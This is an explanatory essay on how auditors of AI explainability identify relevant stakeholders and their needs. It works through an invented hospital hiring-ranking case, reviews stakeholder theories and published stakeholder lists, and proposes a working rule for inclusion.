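# Identifying stakeholders and what they need from explanations in an audit of an AI system

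## What an explainability audit is and why it starts with stakeholders

An explainability audit is a structured check of whether the explanations given for an AI system meet stated requirements for the people who need them. It examines what stakeholders can find out about the system, whereas accuracy and security audits examine what the system does. Stakeholders are all the people and organisations involved with the system or affected by it.

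*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In an invented example, a public hospital group in an EU country buys a system that ranks about 4,000 job applications a year. Recruiters read the ranking and see, next to each name, the factors that moved the application up or down. Rejected applicants get a short automated explanation that other candidates matched the requirements of the post more closely.

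The list of factors and the rejection text are both intended as explanations. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), an AI explanation should make clear how the system got from a particular input to its output, or why it gave that output. Many explanations come from a second algorithm, separate from the model that made the prediction, which is one reason they can misdescribe the model. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares earlier definitions and merges them into one, in which an explanation is a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. Because this definition includes the recipient, a list of weighted factors can be an explanation for a software developer but not for a nurse who has applied for a job.

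*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit as a structured process for assessing an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, regulations or norms. Financial auditors have accounting rules for this purpose. For explanations, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that even the EU's AI Act offers no specific rules or techniques for achieving explainability in relation to audits. The auditor therefore has to work out many of the requirements before checking anything.

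The hospital group could use its own internal audit department or hire a contractor, such as an audit firm. An independent body could also do the audit. Verma and colleagues count standards bodies, researchers and civil society groups among the possible external auditors. Internal auditors have easier access to the data and the staff, but outsiders tend not to find their results credible, and organisations rarely publish them. Kim and colleagues note that external auditors may never get the critical data. A contractor is outside the team that built or runs the system, but is still paid by the organisation under audit. The choice of auditor probably also affects whom the auditor thinks to ask. An internal auditor can easily talk to the hospital's recruiters but has no standing contact with the applicants it rejected.

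### The 2021 proposal and what followed it

Explainability had received only brief mentions in the auditing literature when Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, proposed audits devoted to it, with certificates as a possible outcome. Their main claim was that no single discipline can define the requirements. They set out four perspectives, each with several sample dimensions for an auditor to examine. Here is one dimension of each, applied to the hospital:

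| Perspective | Sample dimension | Question for the hospital's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Faithfulness | Do the factors next to a name accurately describe how the system ranked that application? |
| Psychological | Understandability | Does the information help the people who receive it to understand the ranking better? |
| Legal | Data protection | Does the hospital have a legal basis for processing the applicants' data? |
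| Ethical | Moral right to explanation | Does a rejected applicant learn enough to contest the decision? |

An explanation can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that explains a credit refusal to a lay customer with the output of SHAP, a method that assigns each input a numerical share in the result. The numbers may be faithful to the system, but the customer can't use them. In another of their examples, the bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan. That explanation would pass a technical check and the customer would understand it, but the bank deliberately withholds a simpler one, which is that the system would also have approved her if she had been a man.

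Langer, Baum and colleagues published the proposal as a five-page workshop paper. They called their dimensions a rough description, offered them as a starting point for a checklist, and left the concrete audit process to later work.

Some of that work now exists, though not all of it was meant as an answer to them, and the first of it came from standards bodies. The engineering association IEEE issued standard 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard defines five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The German DIN SPEC 92001-3 followed in August 2023 with guidance on explainability across a model's life cycle, though it is not a requirements specification, according to its scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC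 92001-3* (2023). The international body ISO (2025) then published ISO/IEC TS 6254, which describes approaches and methods for achieving stakeholders' explainability objectives. An auditor can borrow from all three, but somebody still has to find out what those objectives are for the hospital's applicants.

Researchers have built tests for the technical row of the table. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) combines the stability and fidelity of explanations into a single trust score, and reports models whose predictions are near-perfect but whose explanations are unstable or empty. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a procedure that matches similar people across protected groups and tests statistically whether their explanations differ. To judge whether an explanation of a single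 decision holds in its neighbourhood, an auditor needs to observe several cases from that neighbourhood, but such cases almost never turn up in high-dimensional data. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that an auditor who sees only decisions and their explanations cannot make this judgement in typical modern settings. The hospital's auditor should therefore ask the vendor for more than a sample of past rankings with their factor lists.

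Two further works come closer to a full process. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) lays out a step-by-step workflow for systems that look for defects in products. The first step is to decide what the explanation is for, because human review and automated follow-up need different criteria. Kim and colleagues wrote an interview protocol for every stakeholder of an AI system, from leaders and developers to end users and impacted communities. They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the framework. The early evidence is encouraging, but the framework assesses AI systems as a whole rather than focusing on explanations. The 2021 gap has narrowed mostly on the technical side. In August 2026, Leue and colleagues still found no universally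 applicable definition of explainable systems or guide for developing them.

### From an explanation to a satisfied need

The reason to begin an audit with stakeholders comes from a companion paper, *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021). Explanations exist to satisfy stakeholders' desiderata, which the paper defines as their interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system. The paper's model describes how explanations are supposed to do this.

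The chain begins with an explainability approach, which is any method or procedure that gives people information meant to help them understand a system or its outputs. At the hospital, this includes the software that computes the factors and the template that produces the rejection text. It could also include a person, such as a recruiter who phones an applicant to explain the result.

The approach provides explanatory information in some format, such as a sentence or a chart. The information may name causes, contrast the actual outcome with another one, or describe what would have had to be different.

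The recipient engages with the information and, if things go well, forms a more accurate mental picture of how the system works. Researchers can measure this understanding, for example by showing a recruiter an unfamiliar application and asking where the system would rank it or which change would move it up.

Understanding then affects how far the desiderata are satisfied. Langer, Oster and colleagues emphasize this order. In their model, an explanation helps only through the understanding it produces, so even a faithful list of factors satisfies no one if nobody understands it.

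Context affects two of the links, from information to understanding and from understanding to satisfaction. A recruiter with eighty applications to read before lunch will get less out of a detailed explanation than the same recruiter on a quiet day. Context also includes the outcome. People ask for reasons more when a decision goes against them, and the paper cites an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations changed how fair people found a result only when it had violated their expectations. Recruiters and rejected applicants therefore differ in context, whatever their prior knowledge.

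The chain is a conceptual model, and most of the publications that Langer, Oster and colleagues reviewed asserted, without testing, that explanations help with some desideratum. More understanding also does not always bring more satisfaction. Someone who learns under which conditions a system fails may justifiably trust it less. The model is most useful to an auditor for locating faults. If a need goes unmet, the auditor can ask whether the recipient failed to understand, and if so, whether the information was unsuitable or the approach could never have produced anything better.

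That diagnosis depends on distinguishing two ways a desideratum can be satisfied. It is substantially satisfied if the system has the property the stakeholder wants, and epistemically satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether and to what extent the system has it. Say an applicant wants the ranking to be fair, but the system marks people down for years spent caring for a child. If the explanation discloses this, the applicant can see that the ranking is unfair, so the desideratum is epistemically but not substantially satisfied. Better wording won't fix this, because the ranking itself has to change. If the system is fair but the applicant gets only the sentence about better-matched candidates, the desideratum is substantially but not epistemically satisfied, because the applicant can't tell that the ranking is fair.

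Explanations can help people tell whether a system meets any given desideratum (the epistemic facet), but only sometimes help the system meet it (the substantial facet). An explainability audit therefore deals mainly with the epistemic facet. Because the fairness of a ranking is a fact about the system, one competent investigator could in principle establish it for everybody. But the ability to tell that the ranking is fair varies from person to person, so the auditor has to assess it separately for recruiters, applicants and anyone else with a stake in the answer.

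### Why the list of stakeholders decides the verdict

Write the auditor's list as a set *L* of pairs (*s*, *d*), where *s* is a stakeholder group and *d* a desideratum of that group. In the simplest kind of audit, the system passes if its explanations serve every pair in *L*. Now delete a pair. A system that passed before will still pass, and a system that failed may now pass as well. Omissions from the list can only ever flatter the system, and nothing in the remaining results will show that they happened. (Padding the list has its own cost. Langer, Oster and colleagues point out that some desiderata are not justified, such as a wish for details of a selection test that would let candidates game it.)

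The same paper distinguishes searching for a suitable explainability approach from evaluating one already in use, and an audit of an existing system is a case of evaluation. Langer, Oster and colleagues say that even when the explanations satisfy all the desiderata identified so far, the evaluator must make sure that no important stakeholder or desideratum has been missed. They recommend involving experts in disciplines such as law, sociology, psychology, philosophy and computer science, along with domain experts such as personnel managers. This is sensible advice, since a mixed team will surely think of more groups than a team of engineers would. But they do not give a method for searching or a way to tell when the search has gone far enough. They also say that their own five stakeholder classes (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators) are not necessarily exhaustive.

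Suppose the hospital's auditor skips the check and treats the recruiters as the people who need explanations. This is an easy mistake to make, since recruiters work with the system every day and the hospital can supply their names. In interviews, they say they want to know why an application ranks where it does, so that they can overrule the system when it has missed something, and they need to be able to read the reasons quickly. The auditor confirms that the factor lists are faithful to the model. In a test, recruiters predict the ranks of new applications well and spot the planted errors. The system passes the audit because every link in the chain holds and both desiderata are satisfied.

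One of the rejected applicants is a nurse with a foreign diploma, which the system failed to recognise and counted as no diploma. The nurse wants to know whether the rejection rests on a mistake and whether there are grounds to contest it. The nurse can't learn either from the sentence about better-matched candidates, which is the same for an applicant with a misread diploma as for one with no diploma. In the terms of the model, the fault lies with the information, because the nurse could not get the necessary understanding from it even by reading carefully. This would not be hard to fix, since the system already computes the relevant factor and displays it to recruiters.

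The recruiters answered honestly, and the auditor's tests of the pairs on the list were sound. But the auditor didn't test the rejection text, because recruiters don't need it. More interviews with recruiters would have made the auditor more confident in the same verdict.

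## Deciding who counts as a relevant stakeholder

An auditor who interviewed only recruiters could still claim to have covered all relevant stakeholders, because the phrase has no definite meaning without a rule for who is relevant. Auditors therefore need to choose that rule before they search for groups. The choice has large consequences because identifying stakeholders "directly determines whose values, concerns, and perspectives will be represented", according to Northeastern University's guide to value sensitive design (an approach to building technology around human values).

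### Three rules and whom they let in

The widest rule in common use comes from the management scholar R. Edward Freeman, who in 1984 defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives. Freeman was writing about corporate strategy, so an auditor has to replace "the achievement of an organisation's objectives" with "the AI system". The rule then clearly covers the recruiters, the rejected applicants, the hospital's management and the vendor. It also covers the ward that stays short of a nurse, the patients on that ward, the nurse's family and the neighbouring hospital that hires the nurse instead. The rule is good for brainstorming, but it can't serve as a standard for a finished list because every such list leaves out someone who fits the definition.

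Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a narrower test in 1997, based on three attributes. A group has power if it can get the organisation to do something it would otherwise not do, whether by force, money or prestige. Its claim is legitimate if people generally regard it as proper under the norms of their society. The claim is urgent if it matters a great deal to the group and can't wait. A group with none of these attributes isn't a stakeholder in this model. The model predicts that managers will give a group more attention the more of these attributes they see in it.

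Rejected applicants have legitimacy and urgency but lack power. The hospital invited them to apply and processed their data, so few people would dispute that their interest in a correct ranking is legitimate. Their claim is urgent because the post goes to somebody else within weeks. But one applicant among 4,000 a year can't make the hospital do anything, and the applicants don't know one another. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called such groups "dependent" because they need somebody more powerful to take up their case. One of their examples was the residents near the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, who had to rely on the state government and the courts. Recruiters have all three attributes, since they can ignore the ranking, need it for their work and have deadlines to meet.

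Ranking stakeholders by influence alone can leave out affected people altogether. *A Method for Analyzing Stakeholders' Influence* (Linåker, Regnell and Damian, 2022) shows firms how to find out who shapes an open-source software project. The analyst collects the project's issue trackers and mailing lists, and gives each participant in a discussion a weight equal to their share of the contributions. The analyst then uses the resulting network to calculate a score for each stakeholder's influence. If the hospital's auditor did this with the minutes of project meetings and the support tickets sent to the vendor, the recruiters, the IT department and the vendor would all get scores. The applicants would be missing from the ranking because they contributed to none of these discussions. Linåker and colleagues define stakeholders to include people whom a system merely affects, but such people don't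 appear in the data that the method uses, which hardly matters for a firm looking for allies in a software project.

None of this refutes the three-part test, which Mitchell, Agle and Wood offered as an account of whom managers do attend to. They treated whom managers ought to attend to as a separate question. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) maps the large literature that has since developed around the model. People often use the model to set priorities, but an auditor who does so will overlook the same people managers do. If a newspaper ran a story about the nurse's misread diploma, the applicants would gain power, and therefore priority, although their need for an explanation would not have changed.

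An auditor can still use the test to predict which stakeholders the hospital will leave off its list. If the test describes managers correctly, the list will be fairly complete for powerful groups but incomplete for others. The auditor should therefore look hardest for groups that have legitimate and urgent claims but no power.

Value sensitive design defines stakeholders without reference to their power. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines direct stakeholders as the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all other parties affected by its use. It says designers often ignore indirect stakeholders, and gives the example of computerised medical records, whose designers considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

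Rejected applicants don't fit neatly into either class. They never open the software, but they do receive a text that it produces, and contact with the output is enough to make them direct stakeholders under this definition. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe indirect stakeholders as people who never or rarely interact with the system as end users, and on that wording the applicants look indirect. The auditor needn't spend long on the label, since both classes count as stakeholders. (One person can also belong to both. A recruiter who applies for a post at another of the group's hospitals is a user of one ranking and an entry in the next.)

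The distinction is more useful as a prompt to look for indirect stakeholders, the people affected by the system who don't interact with it, once the auditor has listed everyone who does. Friedman and colleagues' 2017 survey mentions a mobile app for bus passengers, for which this kind of analysis identified bus drivers as a key group. Without the prompt, people seem to skip this step. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 recent papers on cultural bias in language technology and found that only two distinctly identified the indirect stakeholders. The sample is small and comes from a single-author course project, so it is only weak evidence of how common the omission is.

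Power differences still exist in a workplace such as a hospital even when the definition of a stakeholder leaves power out. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* warns that low-level employees may have little control over a system they work with, and recommends giving them ways to contribute that carry as little risk as possible. But this advice only covers interviewing. Friedman and Hendry wrote in 2019, as quoted in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, that how best to account for power relations more generally "remains an open question". For the narrower purpose of an audit, a defensible partial answer seems to be that the auditor should ignore power when deciding which groups to list, but give it considerable weight when deciding how to approach them. A junior recruiter, for example, may not want to criticise a system that the head of personnel chose.

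### Who has a say and who ought to

The auditor applies all three rules alone, with whatever assumptions they bring. Critical systems heuristics, a method that the systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed in the 1980s, can expose those assumptions. *Critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2010) calls them boundary judgements, which are decisions, often unnoticed, about what to include and what to leave out. It lists twelve questions for uncovering them, three for each of four issues, which i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) calls the basis of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy.

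Each question has an "is" form and an "ought" form, and the useful information lies in the difference between the two answers. Here is one question from each of the four sets, with answers that the hospital's auditor might plausibly arrive at:

| Question | Who it is | Who it ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from the system? | The recruitment department, which saves reading time | Also the wards that need staff, and the applicants, who should get a fair comparison |
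| Who controls the conditions for its success? | Hospital management, and the vendor, which wrote the rejection text | Management, with a check it does not control, such as a body that hears applicants' complaints |
| Who provides the relevant knowledge? | The vendor's engineers and the recruiters | Also somebody who can assess foreign nursing diplomas |
| Who represents the people affected but not involved? | Nobody | Somebody independent of the hospital who knows the applicants' situation |

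The auditor can fill in the middle column from contracts, minutes and a few conversations. The entries in the right-hand column have to be argued for, and another auditor might fill it in differently. Even so, each gap reveals someone the recruiters-only audit missed. The question about knowledge leads to a person who could have spotted the problem with the nurse's diploma before any applicant complained.

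The question about representation is the hardest to answer well. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* words part of it as who argues the case of stakeholders "who cannot speak for themselves". Rejected applicants can speak for themselves, but nobody has invited them to. If the auditor takes the easier route of inviting a nurses' union instead, Ulrich and Reynolds would have them ask on what basis the union claims to represent the applicants. This matters here because a union of employed nurses may have little contact with applicants from abroad and might even see them as competition.

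Ulrich and Reynolds find that many people, especially in groups, do better if they begin with the "ought" answers. Starting there also sets the standard for judging the current arrangement before anyone describes it. Reynolds evaluated three rural development projects in Botswana that aimed at participatory planning. Before assessing what the projects did, Reynolds wrote down an ideal version of such planning as a declared starting point, open to later revision. The hospital's auditor could do the same on the first day, before the personnel department explains who the stakeholders are.

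The method's questions serve to reveal boundaries and open them to review. Ulrich and Reynolds say that people often misunderstand this purpose, and that nobody can settle the right answers by expertise. The method therefore won't produce a list of stakeholders, but an auditor with a deadline still has to decide whom to include.

### Where to stop

One objection to any rule that includes affected people is that it sets no clear limit on who counts. For example, if the system ranks a nurse low, a ward may stay short-staffed, which may delay a patient's operation by a month and leave the patient's employer to find cover. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some designs one could probably call every human an indirect stakeholder of some sort. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that listing all the indirect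 stakeholders of large language models can seem intractable and that no formula exists for deciding which of them to put first.

Ulrich gives up on completeness and would rather judge analysts by how consciously and openly they draw their boundaries. C. West Churchman, the systems thinker whose work Ulrich built on, wanted analysts to keep including more of the world in their picture of a problem. That standard would favor whichever analyst took on the biggest problem, and Ulrich, who had worked as a policy analyst, came to see the task as heroic and never-ending.

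This is partly persuasive, because it frees the auditor from having to follow the chain to the patient's employer. But an auditor could openly announce that only recruiters count, and the audit would still not help the nurse. Ulrich would reply that the people concerned must be able to challenge the boundary, and that the announcement lets them do so. That only works if the nurse hears about the audit, so the auditor needs a criterion for who counts as well as openness.

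One possible criterion is how severely the system affects people. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. The 2017 survey keeps this rule of thumb, adds that a strong effect weighs more when a moral issue is involved, and recommends first listing as many groups as possible. Ziems and colleagues offer questions for the same purpose: who has little representation in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm now or later, and who might receive unintended benefits.

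Severity has two weaknesses as a stopping rule. The auditor has to estimate it before talking to the people concerned, and someone who has never looked for work with a foreign diploma may well underestimate how much a rejection harms an applicant. The second weakness is that people with a lot at stake don't always need an explanation. A patient on a short-staffed ward may suffer more from a bad ranking than an applicant with two other offers, but the factors behind an individual ranking would be of no use to the patient. The patient wants competent nurses, and an accuracy audit is a much better way to find out whether the system selects them.

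So a second criterion is whether an explanation would let the group judge or do anything. If no explanation could bring a group any epistemic satisfaction, the group doesn't belong in an explainability audit, however badly the system treats it, though it may urgently need a different audit. The auditor has to consider the best explanation that somebody could realistically provide. The nurse can't do anything with the present rejection text, but applicants might still be able to use a better explanation. The auditor also shouldn't drop people who would complain just because the hospital has no complaints procedure.

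This criterion is too broad on its own. Almost anyone could form a judgement about the hospital's system after reading a good description of it, including people who are only curious. It needs to be combined with severity, or with a similar requirement that the person have a stake in the system.

The third safeguard is a written reason for each exclusion. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues ask designers to justify the groups they include, and say that the reasons for not engaging certain groups can be equally important. They may be more important in an audit, because the results won't show that a group is missing. A written reason shows the omission and lets readers dispute it. But it can't help with a group that nobody thought of, and writing a reason down doesn't make it a good one. This safeguard is a check on the other two, not a replacement for them.

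### A working rule

Put together, these answers give a rule that an auditor can apply. It is a synthesis. None of the works above states it in this form, and it has no track record in real audits. A group is relevant to an explainability audit if both of these hold:

1. **Stake.** Its members work with the system, decide about it or oversee it, or the system could make a serious difference to their lives, or a smaller difference to the lives of a great many of them.
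2. **Use.** Some explanation that somebody could realistically give would let them judge whether the system meets a need of theirs, or do something they otherwise couldn't.

A group's power does not affect whether it is listed. If the auditor is unsure about either condition, the group stays on the list until there is evidence that the condition fails. For each group left off, the auditor records which condition fails and why. A group that is legally entitled to an explanation goes on the list even if it fails a condition.

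Rejected applicants clearly count as relevant stakeholders. They have lost the chance of a job, and a better text would let the nurse see, in time to object, that the system misread the diploma. The recruiters also meet the rule's test, so applying it would have added people to the recruiters-only list without removing anyone.

The audit can clearly exclude the neighbouring hospital. It counts as a stakeholder under Freeman's rule because it competes for the same nurses, but it fails both conditions. The system changes the hospital's supply of candidates only slightly. The hospital might have a commercial interest in how its competitor ranks people, but an explanation wouldn't help it judge whether the system meets any need that the audit should protect. The written reason for excluding it takes only two lines.

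People who never apply because they know that software will rank them are harder to classify. The system has produced no output about them, the hospital has no record of them, and they have no power over it. The auditor can't be sure that they exist or know how many there are. Still, someone who avoids a public employer for this reason may lose as much as someone the system ranks last, so their stake could be serious.

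Whether an explanation would help people who don't apply depends on why they stay away. Some may believe that no human reads the applications, which is false here, or that the system discards foreign diplomas, which is sometimes true. A paragraph in the job advertisement about what the system counts and what recruiters do with the ranking would let them judge whether their fear is justified before deciding whether to apply. They belong on the list provisionally, until the auditor finds out whether any exist. They should be listed separately from rejected applicants, because they need general information before they decide whether to apply, while rejected applicants need information about their own case afterward. Others may refuse on principle to let software rank them. They already know that the employer uses such software, which is enough for them to decide, so the auditor can leave them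 off the list and record why.

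## Starting from published lists of stakeholder classes

The working rule lets an auditor judge a group once somebody has thought of it. The easiest way to think of groups is to start from an existing list of stakeholder classes. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining AI systems, have published several since 2018. An auditor can go through one in an afternoon and ask who at the hospital fits each class. How far to trust the result depends on how the researchers arrived at their classes.

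### Where the lists come from

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) identifies six roles, drawn from discussions of many machine learning scenarios and from earlier literature. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions informed by those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

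One of their scenarios, a loan application, resembles the hospital's. The employee who deals with the customer is only an operator, because senior staff have already decided how the lender acts on the system's output, so the senior staff are the executors. Similarly, if the head of personnel has told recruiters to invite the top twenty applicants for each post, the recruiters are operators and the head of personnel is the executor. If the recruiters may overrule the ranking, they are both operators and executors. The executor role also includes people an auditor could easily overlook, such as a ward manager who picks a nurse from a shortlist without seeing the ranking behind it. The roles can be hard to assign. In a medical advice scenario, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor is the doctor, who recommends a treatment, or the patient, who accepts it.

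The same five researchers published a second classification that year in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018). They argued, without surveying anyone, that people mean different things by "explainable" because four communities want explanations for different reasons. Developers want to test and debug their systems. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, a broad group that includes policy-makers, lawyers, journalists and critics, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Users want help deciding how to act on an output.

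The user class in Preece and colleagues' scheme is too broad for an auditor. In their example of an insurance company that uses AI to decide whether to sell someone a policy, the employee at the screen, the company's director and the clients are all users. The recruiters, the head of personnel and the rejected nurse would likewise share one class. Preece and colleagues also observe that users, unlike the other three communities, generally don't write the literature on explainability, which may be why their class is the broadest.

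In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 400 publications and found almost no agreement among them on what explanations are for. They sorted the goals into nine types, such as fairness and privacy awareness, and named the main audiences for each. The audiences are domain experts and other users of the model, people affected by its decisions, managers and board members, developers and data scientists, and regulators. Their diagram of these audiences is partly modelled on one from IBM.

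Langer and colleagues followed that list and gave the classes shorter names: users, affected parties, deployers, developers and regulators. They count hiring managers among the typical users. They then searched the literature for desiderata and matched each one to the classes most likely to hold it. When a desideratum appeared in a publication without a named stakeholder, they assigned a class themselves, mostly by common sense.

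The four lists are similar, but this is weak evidence that they are complete, because they were not developed independently. Two come from the same five people, three of whom worked at IBM. The third draws on an IBM diagram, and the fourth draws on the third.

### Groups that later work adds

Rebstadt, Remark and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Personalized Explanations for AI Systems*, studied one profession, financial auditing. They searched nine databases, narrowed 1,086 results to 63 relevant publications, and interviewed seven experienced practitioners. Together, the interviewees named eleven stakeholders. All seven mentioned the professional association, which sets the auditing standards, and five mentioned certifiers. Even with only seven interviews, the study found a group, professional associations, that has no class in any of the four general lists.

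For a much larger study, *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people in ten private organisations who develop or use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They recruited people through their professional network and by asking participants for further names. The interviews took 45 minutes on average. Participants first described their daily work and their concerns about harm from AI, then said what they understood by explainability and transparency. The researchers coded the answers for who needs what information, then for other recurring themes.

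The study adds roles inside organisations that earlier work had mostly left out, including legal and risk teams, product managers, user-experience designers and customer service. Developers and quality assessors wanted technical details so that they could choose and debug models, while designers and product managers wanted information to pass on to customers or an ethics review board. The hospital also has staff who need to pass explanations on. When a rejected applicant phones to ask what went wrong, somebody in the personnel office has to answer, and that person may know only what is in the rejection text.

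An auditor can learn much less from the study about people outside the organisation. Balayn and colleagues report that every participant in the end-user category wanted to know who had created the model. But only 2% of all participants mentioned this, so the category can't have contained more than one or two people. Nobody took part only as someone affected by somebody else's use of a model.

Other suggested additions are not based on a study. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) review earlier lists and propose a dozen more groups, among them procurement officers, trainers, rights advocates and guardians. Dehghani's (2025) master's thesis on a technical explanation method, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, includes verification bodies and advocacy groups. An auditor can use such suggestions freely, since applying the working rule will remove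 any group that doesn't belong.

| Group | Preece and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Later additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who build the system | Developers | Creators | Developers, data scientists, product owners | Developers | Systems integrators |
| People who work with its outputs | Users | Operators, executors | Domain experts, other users | Users | None |
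| People who decide to use it | Within users | None | Managers, board members | Deployers | Procurement officers |
| People its outputs affect | Within users | Decision-subjects | Users affected by decisions | Affected parties | Guardians |
| People who check or regulate it | Within ethicists | Examiners | Regulatory entities | Regulators | Certifiers, verification bodies |
| People whose data trained it | None | Data-subjects | None | None | None |
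| Researchers in AI theory | Theorists | Within creators | None | None | None |
| Critics and commentators | Ethicists | None | None | None | Rights advocates, advocacy groups |
| People who pass explanations on | None | None | None | None | Trainers, legal teams, customer service |
| Bodies that set a profession's standards | None | None | None | None | Professional associations |

Only one of the four original lists has a separate class for data-subjects, and only one has classes for theorists and for critics. An auditor who picked a single list would therefore miss at least one of these groups, and merging all the lists takes little extra time.

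### Describing people by what they know

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that lists of roles are the wrong tool, because a role mixes up what a person knows with what the person needs. One of its examples is the list of model builders, breakers and consumers that *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found in industry. A "consumer" of a diagnostic system could be a doctor or a patient, who need different explanations because they differ in medical knowledge. Role lists also tend to reserve certain needs for certain roles; most, for example, treat debugging as something developers do.

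Suresh and colleagues describe people by three kinds of knowledge instead. Formal knowledge is theory learned through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, usually with tools, and comes from practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's experience and culture. Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the milieu, the physical and social setting in which people meet the system. This makes nine combinations, and one person can have several.

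The framework describes needs separately, on three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding and trust. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving the model, justifying a decision or contesting one. The bottom level has five tasks that serve these objectives, such as detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour.

The nurse with the foreign diploma has formal and instrumental knowledge of nursing, and personal knowledge of looking for work with a foreign qualification. The nurse's objective is to contest the rejection, and the task is to detect a mistake. A recruiter who wants to know when to overrule the ranking has a different objective but the same task. The nurse can also help debug the system, since nobody at the vendor knows what the diploma covers, but an auditor who assumed that only developers need to debug would not think to ask the nurse.

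Suresh and colleagues tested the framework by coding 58 papers with it, and at least two of them read each one. They found every combination of knowledge and every need in more than one paper. Some needs get little attention in the literature. Debugging came up in 21 papers, but contesting a decision came up in only seven and understanding how one's data is used in only six. Other needs didn't fit the framework, such as persuading the user, which they left out because the company imposes it on the person. They also admit that "personal knowledge" and "milieu" are broad categories that may in time group things that should be separate.

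This test shows that the vocabulary fits the research literature, but not that an auditor who uses it will find more people or more needs. An auditor also needs names of classes to know whom to contact, and a term like "personal knowledge of the milieu" doesn't provide one.

The framework is more useful for deciding who can represent a class. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students might stand in for doctors in a study because they share the doctors' formal knowledge, but that a study of loan explanations may not be valid if its participants lack the kind of personal experience that applicants have. So the hospital's auditor shouldn't let local nursing students stand in for nurses trained abroad, because the students know nursing but have never had to convince an employer to recognize a foreign diploma.

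### People with several roles

Hoffman and colleagues doubt that stakeholders come in distinct groups. They held structured interviews with 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had worked with AI or autonomous systems, and first established which roles each person felt able to speak for. All but two had experience in more than one role. For example, a developer may also train users, and an end user may write some software. The researchers conclude that different groups need different kinds of explanations "only to a limited extent", because needs depend on what a person is doing at the time. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarizes the study and adds that interviewees sometimes took the viewpoint of roles other than their own. An earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (Hoffman, Klein and colleagues,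 2021), called the concept of a stakeholder misleading and recommended speaking of roles instead.

However, the interviewees were an unusual group. All had postgraduate degrees, 16 of the 18 were men, and the researchers recruited them for their professional experience with such systems. People like this often move between jobs in the field, so the overlap between developer, trainer and team leader isn't surprising. A nurse whose application fails doesn't normally go on to work for the vendor. The study is good evidence that professional roles overlap, but it provides little evidence about whether the roles of recruiter and rejected applicant do.

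Langer and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. Their classes are prototypes, one person can belong to several, and an analyst can divide any class further, for instance into novice and expert developers. Tomsett and colleagues likewise allow any combination of their six roles. If a class only describes how someone relates to a system, it is very close to what Hoffman and colleagues mean by a role, and the two positions differ little.

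An interviewer has to ask people what capacity they are speaking in, because someone may belong to more than one stakeholder class. One interview may identify needs for two classes, but the auditor should be careful about counting it twice. A recruiter who has also applied for a post in the group knows from work how the ranking operates, so they can't show what an ordinary applicant fails to understand.

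An auditor is free to split the affected parties by age, language, profession or place of training. Place of training is the one that matters in the hospital case, but the published lists don't indicate which division to use.

### A first list for the hospital

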